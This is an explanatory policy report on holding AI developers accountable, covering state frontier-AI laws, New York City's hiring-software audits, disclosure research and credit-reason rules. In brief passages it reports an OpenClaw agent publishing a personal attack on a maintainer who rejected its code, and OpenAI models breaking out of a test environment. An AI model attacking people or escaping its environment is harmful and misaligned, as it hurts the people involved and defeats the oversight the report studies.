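# Holding AI developers answerable: named owners, independent validation and sanctions

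## What it means for a developer to be answerable

Accountability is an arrangement under which those who hold power must explain how they used it, and may face sanctions if the explanation is inadequate. Ministers answer to parliaments in this way, and doctors to disciplinary tribunals. Accountability for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) is still taking shape. Much of the early effort has gone into publication. Laws in California, New York and Illinois, for example, require the largest developers to publish safety documents. Publication is only one part of accountability, and several other parts must also be in place before a company has to answer to anyone for a harm.

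The word "accountability" is often used loosely. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) cites a survey of bills in the US Congress between 2001 and 2006. In each two-year term, 50 to 70 bills had the word in their title, and most hardly used it again. Bovens separates two uses of the word: as a virtue, it praises open and fair conduct, and as a mechanism, it describes a relation between institutions in which one can call the other to account. A developer may have the virtue without the mechanism. If nobody has the right to demand its safety reports, it can publish candid ones for years and then stop when candour harms its interests.

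### Explaining, questioning, facing consequences

Much of the later work on AI takes its definition of accountability from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is at issue. The forum is whoever receives the explanation, such as a regulator, a court, a board or a parliamentary committee. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the conduct and the adequacy of the information, and can pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences.

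Each step excludes something that often passes for accountability. A statement to the general public does not meet the definition because no particular body receives it and can examine it, so Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability. A voluntary briefing where no one can ask questions does not meet it either. The last step is less strict. Bovens writes of "consequences" where others write of "sanctions", to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. The consequence may also come from a different body, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament puts pressure on the minister. An outside evaluator of AI models with no power to fine could therefore be part of a working arrangement, provided that someone with power acts on its findings.

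Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds all three steps of this pattern in a single clause of Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced their king to accept in 1215. Twenty-five elected barons formed the forum. Any four of them could bring an offence before the king or the chief justice and claim redress. If they got no redress, the barons could use force.

In 1999 the political scientist Andreas Schedler divided accountability into two parts, answerability and enforcement. Ackerman (2004), in *Accountability & Society*, quotes him as defining answerability as the duty of officials to inform others and explain what they are doing, and enforcement as the capacity to impose sanctions on those who violate their duties. Bovens's explaining and questioning belong to answerability, and his consequences to enforcement. From here on, answerability means the duty to explain and justify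 one's conduct to a body entitled to ask, and accountability means answerability together with the possibility of consequences.

Explanation without consequences falls short because a company that risks nothing can answer late or vaguely, or stop answering. Kun therefore wants sanctions to be available both for a bad judgement and for refusing to respond, and holds that there is no accountability without them. Fox (2022), in *Accountability Keywords*, notes that some scholars count the ordeal of answering as a consequence in itself, and that punishment can get in the way of learning. Some schemes for reducing medical errors, for example, encourage staff to admit honest mistakes by sparing them punishment. This is a reason to avoid automatic punishment more than a reason to give up the power to punish, and Bovens's definition requires only that consequences be possible. Only a forum that can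 impose penalties can choose to spare a developer that reports its own mistake and fine one that hides it.

Punishment without explanation is the less obvious failure. Fox's example is Richard Nixon, who resigned the US presidency under threat of impeachment and then received a pardon. Losing the office was a heavy sanction, but he never stood trial or had to answer for his crimes. When a developer pays a fine and explains nothing, the public does not learn what went wrong, other developers cannot avoid the same fault, and nobody can judge whether the fine fitted the offence. The developer may also leave the model unchanged. For this reason, Kun adds a final step to his scheme in which the AI system is updated, because he sees penalties as tools for improving later conduct.

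### Five parts, and a triage model

Each of these steps has prerequisites. To explain a model, a company needs a record of what the model is for, how its staff built and tested it, and where it fails. It also needs a named owner who must answer for the model and has the authority to act on it. To question the explanation, a forum needs a way to test it, because the developer holds nearly all the information. That requires an independent check by people who did not build the model and do not gain from its approval. The forum must also learn when something has failed and have the right to ask about it. Finally, there can be consequences only if somebody has the power to impose a sanction.

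Ackerman uses the example of an official who reports having built 300 miles of highway to show how little a record achieves alone. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not reveal whether the concrete is substandard or whether the budget called for 1,000 miles. The colleague who reads the report may also be a subordinate whose job depends on the official's favour, and so be in no position to object.

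A hypothetical case shows how each part matters to someone who has been harmed. A company sells hospitals a triage model, which ranks emergency patients by urgency. Because the model relies heavily on body temperature, it ranks older patients who have serious infections without fever too low. One of them, an 80-year-old woman, waits five hours, goes into septic shock and leaves hospital with permanent kidney damage.

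The company claims in its published description of the model that it flags 95 percent of urgent cases. The claim is true, since the model flagged 952 of 1,000 urgent cases in the company's test. But it flagged only 12 of the 30 older patients without fever (40 percent), compared with 940 of the other 970 patients (97 percent). The group was so small that its very bad result barely changed the average.

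From this description the patient can learn that such a model exists, who makes it and how well it does on average, which gives a lawyer or a journalist a place to start. But she has no right to ask the company anything, and she cannot tell whether the 95 percent holds for people like her. The description may even help the company's defence. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) points out that the developer of a model that performs as promised can say that the misclassifications were expected. Here the company could say that it announced a rate of 95 percent, so the model was expected to miss about one urgent patient in twenty, including her.

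If the company had been required to keep its test results by age and symptom, along with the reasons for its design choices, its records would either contain the 40 percent figure or show that nobody had checked, and either finding would help her.

If the model has a named owner, her question goes to one executive, who has to reply and can withdraw the model or warn the hospitals. Without such a person, her letter may go from customer support to the legal department to a team that has since moved on to another product.

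The independent check is the part that might have spared her the illness. Testers with no stake in the sale, like those the rules on banks' models call for, could have rechecked the results by age group before release and found the gap. But they might have missed it if they had not thought to look separately at patients without fever.

The patient's own hospital would struggle to notice the fault afterwards, because it sees only one late diagnosis, and infections are sometimes diagnosed late even when no model is involved. A regulator that receives reports from forty hospitals can see the pattern, demand the company's file and question the owner about it. Without sanctions, though, the company could answer the questions and change nothing. The type of sanction also matters to the patient, because only damages would pay for her treatment, while a fine goes to the treasury and an order to withdraw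 the model protects later patients.

In this example, every older patient without fever ran the higher risk, but one woman was injured. Cooper and colleagues see this as a real obstacle, because it is hard to settle whether the developer owes an explanation to the whole group or only to the person harmed. A regulator can act for the group and a court can hear the individual, which is a reason to have both.

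### Why AI makes this hard

This section has so far assumed that a fault has one known cause. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the difficulty of finding the cause, and the person behind it, as the problem of many hands, a phrase already used in work on the responsibility of public officials. When many people contribute to an outcome, the people nearest to an accident often didn't make the decision that led to it. Nissenbaum later joined Cooper and colleagues in updating the argument, and their paper sets out the four levels at which she saw the problem. First, no single person in a company makes all the decisions about a piece of software. Second, separate teams write separate modules and borrow others from outside. Third, the finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. Fourth, the fault may lie in the hardware, or where hardware and code meet.

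Machine learning involves more people. One group frames the task and selects the data, another picks the type of model, others train many versions and keep the one that scores best, and another monitors the model in use. The triage fault could have come from training records that contained few older patients, or equally from someone's decision to pick the best version by average accuracy. If the company started from a model that another firm had trained, that model had its own contributors. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless consider tracing such harms a solvable technical problem, which is an argument for keeping the record during the work.

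A forum can also shorten the search for who is responsible. Bovens describes four ways to assign responsibility: treat the organisation as a single actor, start with the person at the top, hold any member liable for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. He finds individual judgement morally the most adequate, though it requires working out who did what, which is difficult when many people were involved. Holding any member liable is quick but seldom fair, because it treats a statistician who processed the data the same as the director who ordered the fraud. Naming an owner is a variant of starting at the top in which the person is chosen before anything goes wrong. This saves the forum the search, but its fairness depends on whether the owner had the power to prevent the harm.

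The people involved also work for different organisations. The developer builds the AI model, and the deployer uses it with customers, patients, staff or others. In the example, the hospital is the deployer. The company can excuse itself by saying that the hospital should have checked the model on its own patients, and the hospital by saying that it relied on the published figure of 95 percent. Cooper and colleagues find it hard to draw the line between a producer's duty to state the limits of a component and a user's duty to check that it suits the purpose. The company has the test results and design files, while the hospital knows who waited and what happened to them, so a forum with power over only one of them gets only part of the evidence.

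In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) looked for the conditions under which accountability for AI fails whatever anyone does. They screened 472 publications from a database search, followed up citations and ended with 15 papers to analyse. They then reread 27 interviews from their broader project on AI accountability, with 13 technical specialists, 7 legal specialists and 7 people who work on the social side of AI. From this material they drew up a list of 20 conditions in nine categories. Finally, they turned the list into 20 questions and, using three public sources, applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision).

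Gaps between organisations turned up equally in the papers and the interviews, with 24 coded passages from each. One engineer compared AI developers to Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined the excuse "I am just using someone else's component." In 20 passages, all from the interviews, people who build or run AI systems were unaware of, or out of touch with, the standards meant for them. The researchers also identified "nominal responsibility", where the person who answers on paper lacks the authority to intervene. Naming an owner risks creating this problem, though the evidence for it here is thin, at three passages from each source. The counts show how much material supports each condition, not how common it is. The original interviewers did not design their questions to probe these conditions, and the researchers warn that the findings may not carry over to healthcare. The study is best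 read as a catalogue of ways responsibility can fail, and it does not estimate how often they would occur in a hospital like the invented one.

The model itself is the nearest cause of the harm, but it is the one party that no forum can punish. Nissenbaum likened blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. An interviewee in the study by Nguyen and colleagues instead compared AI to a dog, because the person it bites sues the owner. Kun's answer to the question in his title is similar. The forum questions a responsible party about the AI, and that party bears the sanction and updates the system. He doubts that present pressures are strong enough to make that party take part. Makers of Wi-Fi equipment submit to compatibility tests because customers will not buy a hotspot that works with only some devices, but a hospital choosing a triage model has no such clear sign of a failure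 that affects 3 percent of urgent cases.

OpenClaw shows what happens when nobody can identify the responsible party. An OpenClaw agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him. It later posted an apology and kept submitting code to other projects. For more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it, and the software's licence disclaimed all liability. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in the case, but acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system.

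Their strongest claim is that accountability can be unachievable regardless of effort, but they apply it in full only where the AI system itself would have to bear the blame. New rules or different incentives would remove most of the other obstacles, and clearly assigning responsibility may be enough to end confusion inside a company. Where only the machine is left to blame, they suggest making people liable regardless of fault or restricting the use of such systems. Even under liability without fault, someone would still have had to find out who was running the agent.

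## What publication achieves without a check

Under a disclosure-only regime, a company must publish information about its products or conduct, but no independent body has to check it. Privacy policies work this way, and the first US state laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) largely do too. Publication alone does not make a company answerable, but supporters of such laws hope that readers will put pressure on the company, and in a few cases readers have done so.

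### From publication to changed conduct

In theory, publication works in four steps. A company publishes a fact about its product. Readers notice and understand the fact. Some of them react, perhaps by buying from a competitor, complaining to a regulator or writing an article. The company then changes the product to win them back, or changes it in advance because it expects the reaction.

Suppose the company that sells the triage model had to publish the model's results by age and symptom. A hospital's purchasing team would see the 40 percent figure for older patients without fever and could refuse to sign until the company retrained the model. If the company publishes only the average, the team won't see that figure and can't act on it.

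Readers often don't act on what companies publish. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of a New York City law on hiring software, reviews earlier research on notices and consent forms. A notice helps only if people can find it, understand it and act on it, and companies have reasons to make each of these harder. One estimate in that research is that a person would need hundreds of hours a year to read all the privacy policies they encounter.

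Companies also decide what to measure and publish. They may avoid measuring a fault that could expose them to a lawsuit, or publish a result only when it makes them look good. In air pollution control, researchers have even found fabricated data, both from regulated firms and from the outside auditors who were supposed to check them.

The worst risks of frontier AI also do not fall on the customer in particular. A hospital that buys a poor triage model harms its own patients, but a business that subscribes to a chatbot is no more exposed than anyone else to a biological attack that the underlying model might assist. The business therefore has little reason to switch supplier over a weak safety document, so pressure on the developer has to come from journalists, researchers, employees and officials.

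### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Their publication duties are nearly identical. Both laws apply to frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put heavier duties on "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million.

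The main document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines that risk narrowly. The developer's model must foreseeably be able to contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The triage model would fall far outside this definition, no matter how many patients it ranked wrongly.

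The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply beyond each threshold, and the review before a release. The company must also explain how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, how it responds to safety incidents, and how it handles risks from using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

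A second document, the transparency report, accompanies each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and the company's website address. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer can put all this in a system card, the account of tests and safeguards that many developers issued with new models before any law required it.

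These duties go beyond ordinary disclosure by making a company's own promises legally binding. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it makes them reasonably and in good faith. In New York, the attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer fails to follow its own framework.

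The two states' wording differs slightly. A Californian developer describes how it "approaches" the ten subjects, while a New York developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. How much the New York wording adds will depend on how strictly officials read it. Both states also require developers to send regular summaries of the risks from internal use to a state office, but not to the public. The summaries are due every three months by default. A Californian developer can set another reasonable schedule itself, whereas a New York developer needs the office's agreement.

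Both laws let companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must describe and justify the redactions where they can, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore recover the missing passages later, but an ordinary reader could not.

### The case for "trust but verify"

Supporters' phrase for this approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill on frontier models. The report did not endorse any particular law. It found that AI companies disclosed too little about their data, safety practices, pre-release testing and the effects of their models after release, and it argued that better information would help consumers and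 later policymakers make decisions.

They did not think publication was enough, and also called for independent checks on safety claims, legal protection for outside evaluators and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm. They described their principles as a package. An analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly presented SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the recommendations, but called it a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency to secure safety and accountability.

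The fullest defence of the law so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It argues that AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in the wrong safeguards, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. Developers hold most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own practices and makes them disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then examine the developers' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules.

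Publication rules have the advantage of not fixing a list of tests in law, since a legislature that had done so in 2024 would have had to rewrite it by now. The published frameworks also give officials something definite to hold a company to, which they lacked when safety commitments were voluntary. But the case for publication depends on somebody verifying what developers publish, and the rules do not require anyone to do so. A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, and it could apparently comply by disclosing that none did. The section that requires summaries on internal use does not oblige the state office receiving them to test them. Illinois, by contrast, will require annual independent audits from 2028.

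*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the gaps to politics and reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. Singer and colleagues write that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, and they call the law a first step. Their support is not an independent endorsement of the 2025 report, since Singer was a lead writer of both that report and theirs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the first report and helped write the second, has since moved to Anthropic, a leading frontier developer.

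Some developers now accept the need for outside checks, at least publicly. *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI backed a California bill to require independent risk assessments and another to set standards for AI auditors. Both were then awaiting the governor's decision.

A more basic problem is that each company writes the rules it has to follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks that developers had published before SB 53 took effect. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks. For loss of control (a model escaping human direction), they typically described open research questions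 instead of safeguards.

A company cannot easily break a promise to keep risk "acceptable", because it also decides what is acceptable. If it instead promises to stop at a particular test score, it can be in breach the day after a model exceeds that score. The duty to comply gives lawyers a reason to make the framework vaguer, and exposes the more careful company to greater legal risk. The 30-day rule on justifying changes offers some protection. The same graders had complained that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders could not tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment. But the rule does not help if the framework was vague from the start.

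### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. The earlier accusation, reported by Fortune (2026) in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group said OpenAI had released the model without the extra safeguards that its Preparedness Framework called for at such a high level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also operate independently over long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, the same document in which it applied the rule.

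In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to serve as the framework California requires. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It also describes three risk tiers. A model in the middle tier for loss of control, for instance, can do complex work about as well as a human expert and reliably evade detection across a variety of tests.

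*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported the second accusation that September. OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and had not assigned a tier in any category in any of the three system cards. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," its founder, Tyler Johnston, told the reporters, adding that a company that has chosen its rules has to follow them.

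OpenAI replied that it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and placed Astra in the highest category for cyber risk. OpenAI (2026) had described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach when it published the newer document. The Midas Project answers that the older framework contains no assessment for loss of control. This concern was not remote, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

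The text of the newer framework supports each side in part. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which allows it to omit them. It set out no tiers for manipulation, where it called its approach exploratory, so it can hardly have broken a promise to assign one there. It promised to document its assessment results in a model report and to publish details in system cards "or in other reporting", but did not clearly promise to print tiers in system cards.

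The complaint is stronger on loss of control. OpenAI stated without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm in that category. It also said its model report is the transparency report required by California law, which must summarize the assessments and their results. A reader who finds no such summary cannot tell whether OpenAI made the assessment and left it out, folded it into some other test, or never made it. Publication allowed the Midas Project to compare two documents and notice the gap, but the group had no power to demand the file that would explain it. The attorney general can investigate, and a violation can carry a fine, but OpenAI did not have to give the group anything more than a statement of confidence.

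### New York City's law on hiring software

An older New York City law better shows what happens when many companies have to publish and few officials check. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers that use such software must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by sex and race, post a summary of the results on their websites, and notify applicants. The law therefore requires a check on the software, but it lacks a reliable way to find out which employers should have posted an audit.

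The audits report impact ratios, which divide each group's success rate by the most successful group's rate. If the software passes 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may keep using software that scores 0.7 as long as it posts the figure. The city expected applicants to read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, which would push employers to use fairer tools.

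In late 2023 Wright and colleagues tested whether job applicants could find employers' audits and notices. They trained 155 students to act as job seekers and gave them up to 30 minutes to search each employer's website and job listings. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that arrived later by email.

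The researchers do not conclude that 95 percent of the employers broke the law, because the law covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. Two companies could use the same product but have different legal duties because they give its score different weight. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might not have heard of the law, might have decided that the law did not apply, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have commissioned an audit and withheld it, sent its notices privately, or posted everything on a page that nobody could find. Some of these are violations and others are not, but an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

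Employers could easily claim to be outside the law. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said that it did not apply to them. One company in the study posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its kind of software.

Suspiciously few of the impact ratios in the published audits, nine out of 386, were below 0.8. People who work in the auditing industry had told interviewers in a companion study that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that line, and some described clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers hid bad results, but employers had a clear incentive to do so, because a low ratio on a public website could become evidence in a discrimination suit, which may cost far more than the city's fine for posting nothing. Employers could also leave out any group that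 made up less than 2 percent of the data. This removed a fifth of the ratios, most of them for indigenous groups.

Even honest and complete audits would have been of limited use to applicants. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages when looking for a notice and 19 when looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. No audit they found explained its figures well enough to guide a decision. Applicants also had no figures on the bias of human recruiters, so they could not know whether avoiding the software would help.

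The city could have made up for some of this by investigating, but its consumer protection department waited for complaints, and applicants who do not know that software has ranked them rarely complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. The comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A software vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the department received two complaints in two years and found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 problems at the same companies.

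The evidence was already public, and the department had read it but missed most of what a more careful examiner saw. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has since promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

The law has still had some effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City to comply. The researchers think the most likely benefit is that employers have to stop, measure and ask whether they need the software at all. Nobody can tell from the published audits whether there is now less discrimination in hiring.

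### When public results changed companies

The best evidence in favour of publication comes from a case in which researchers, rather than the companies, published the results. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru released *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of members of parliament from six countries and named the three suppliers. All three did worst on women with darker skin, with error rates of 20.8 percent for Microsoft, 34.5 percent for the Chinese company Megvii and 34.7 percent for IBM. For men with lighter skin, no error rate exceeded 1 percent.

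*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test a few months later. All three companies had released new versions within seven months. For women with darker skin, Microsoft's error rate had fallen to 1.5 percent, Megvii's to 4.1 percent and IBM's to 17 percent. It also tested two suppliers that the first study had not named. Their error rates for the same group were 31 percent for Amazon and 22.5 percent for Kairos, a smaller company.

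The gap between the named and unnamed companies suggests, but not conclusively, that naming mattered. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos the first time, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew which test they had failed, and improvement on those photographs may not carry over fully to real-world use. Still, errors fell far and quickly, and the companies already had the technical means to fix the fault before the study appeared.

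Advocates of disclosure have long relied on a much older example that has held up less well. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for hygiene that restaurant owners had to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent.

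Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the illness figures with more data. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so hospital admissions would have fallen afterwards in any case. The same method showed the same apparent effect in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. The case therefore gives no good reason to believe that the grades prevented illness. Inspection scores also rose, but this is weaker evidence of better hygiene than it looks, because inspectors may hesitate to deny a restaurant an A now that the grade is displayed in its window.

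The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a public grade, begun in 2023, in which researchers score the large AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and all eight developers that appeared in both editions improved, though OpenAI gained only one point while AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, gained 50. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that the average fell to 40 in 2025 and that Meta dropped from 60 to 31.

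Part of the fall may be due to the scoring criteria, which the researchers revised for the first time in 2025. Scores within that year are easier to compare because every company faced the same criteria. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened after release. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to care about it, and that the industry as a whole has little incentive either way. The 2025 scores predate SB 53, so we can't tell from them whether a legal duty will do better. They also measure only openness, so a company could score well while disclosing that its model is unsafe.

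Outsiders did the measuring in *Gender Shades* and in Los Angeles. Suppliers could not choose the test photographs, and restaurants could not grade themselves. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the developer picks the tests, runs them and summarises the results. *Gender Shades* is therefore good evidence for publishing an independent tester's findings, but much weaker evidence for letting companies publish their own.

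The results were also easy to compare. A customer could see that Microsoft's error rate was lower than IBM's on the same pictures. Frontier developers, however, each define their own thresholds, so one company's middle tier may not match another's. Customers for face analysis could also switch suppliers, and the suppliers knew how to fix the fault. A job applicant who needs work has less choice, and developers had mostly research plans for addressing loss of control. So even an accurate and widely read report on that risk might raise concern without leading to a remedy.

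Finally, restaurants had to display their cards in the window, so customers could see when one was missing. Wright and colleagues propose changes to Local Law 144 that would make missing audits similarly visible. The law would define the software by its purpose, so that employers could not argue that theirs is exempt, and would require them to file audits in a standard format in one public place. For frontier developers, a state could require each transparency report to list every risk category in the company's framework, with either a result or the reason there is none. OpenAI would then have had to account for loss of control in the Astra system card, although readers would still have had to take the company's word for the result.

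## Written explanations that can be tested

A forum does not have to take a company's word if it can check the explanation against other evidence, such as test data, the model itself, or what later happened to the people affected. The evidence it needs depends on what the company is explaining, because "explanation" can mean three quite different documents.

Reasons for an output explain a single result, such as a rejected loan application or a patient's place in a queue. Model documentation describes the whole model, including its purpose and known failures. A release argument explains why the developer judges the model safe enough to use, given the test results. A company can provide any one of these in full without having written the other two.

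The woman in the triage example would learn something different from each. She would learn from the reasons for her ranking that a normal temperature had moved her down the list. This is true but proves little, since a triage model can sensibly use temperature. The model documentation would include the 40 percent figure for older patients without fever, if anyone had calculated it. The release argument would show whether anyone at the company had asked if a good average was enough, and what they decided.

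People who have been refused something need the reasons for the output to correct an error or contest the decision. Hospitals, auditors and inspectors need the model documentation, because a fault that affects a group rarely shows in a single result. A board or regulator that can stop a release needs the argument for release, and a court may want all three after harm has occurred. For the catastrophic risks in the frontier laws, the reasons for an output matter least. If a chatbot has helped someone make a weapon, investigators will mainly want to know what the developer tested for and why it released the model.

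### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since 1976, when Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B sets out the details. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If a lender breaks the Act, the applicant can sue for any loss, plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

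The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes the official interpretation of the rule. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender must include every factor that was a principal reason. If the age of a car counted against the applicant, the lender has to name it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB does not fix the number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

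To pick reasons from a scoring model, a lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. The CFPB accepts either the average of applicants who just passed or the average of all applicants, and any method with substantially similar results. Suppose that a lender requires 200 points and an applicant scores 160:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
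|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 75 | 5 | 100 | 30 |
| Share of card limit in use | 25 | 45 | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 45 | 15 | 35 | 5 |
| Recent applications for credit | 35 | 37 | 2 | 45 | 10 |
| Total | 160 | 202 | 42 | 230 | 70 |

A lender that gives two reasons and compares the applicant with those who just passed would name the share of the card limit in use and the length of the credit history. If it compared the applicant with the average of all applicants instead, it would name payment history and the share of the limit in use. Both notices describe the model accurately and comply, but they give the applicant different things to work on. Anyone who has the scorecard and the averages can redo the subtraction and catch a lender that names the wrong factors.

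### Complex models and a withdrawn circular

The subtraction works because each factor adds its own points to the total. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so there are no separate points to subtract. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) barred lenders from using a model so complex that they could not give specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand their own method was no defence. Under a footnote, lenders that used methods to work out the reasons afterwards had to be able to validate them, because such methods only approximate the model.

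The CFPB withdrew that circular on May 12, 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the proper use of sample refusal forms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. According to a summary of the CFPB's notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency did not question the content of any of the 67 withdrawn documents but had adopted a general policy of not issuing guidance. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a new circular of May 2026 that restates the old position, but the article is a vendor's column in the trade press and therefore weak evidence of what the CFPB has done.

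The duty to give accurate reasons does not depend on either circular. The Act and the official interpretation still require it, and neither makes an exception for complex models. But lenders no longer have the regulator's plain warning about how it reads the rule, and an applicant's lawyer may have to argue the point from the regulation. Other parts of Regulation B have become less secure. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports an October lawsuit over the CFPB's decision to remove or narrow three of the regulation's long-standing protections.

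Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. This goes beyond the federal rule, which lets a lender give "length of residence" as a reason without disclosing the moving date it used, even if that date is wrong.

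### The EU ruling on automated credit checks

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has asked for more than a list of factors. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency. The customer's credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had broken EU data protection law by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this finding then asked the CJEU what the agency had to hand over.

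According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its February 2025 ruling, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few customers could understand it.

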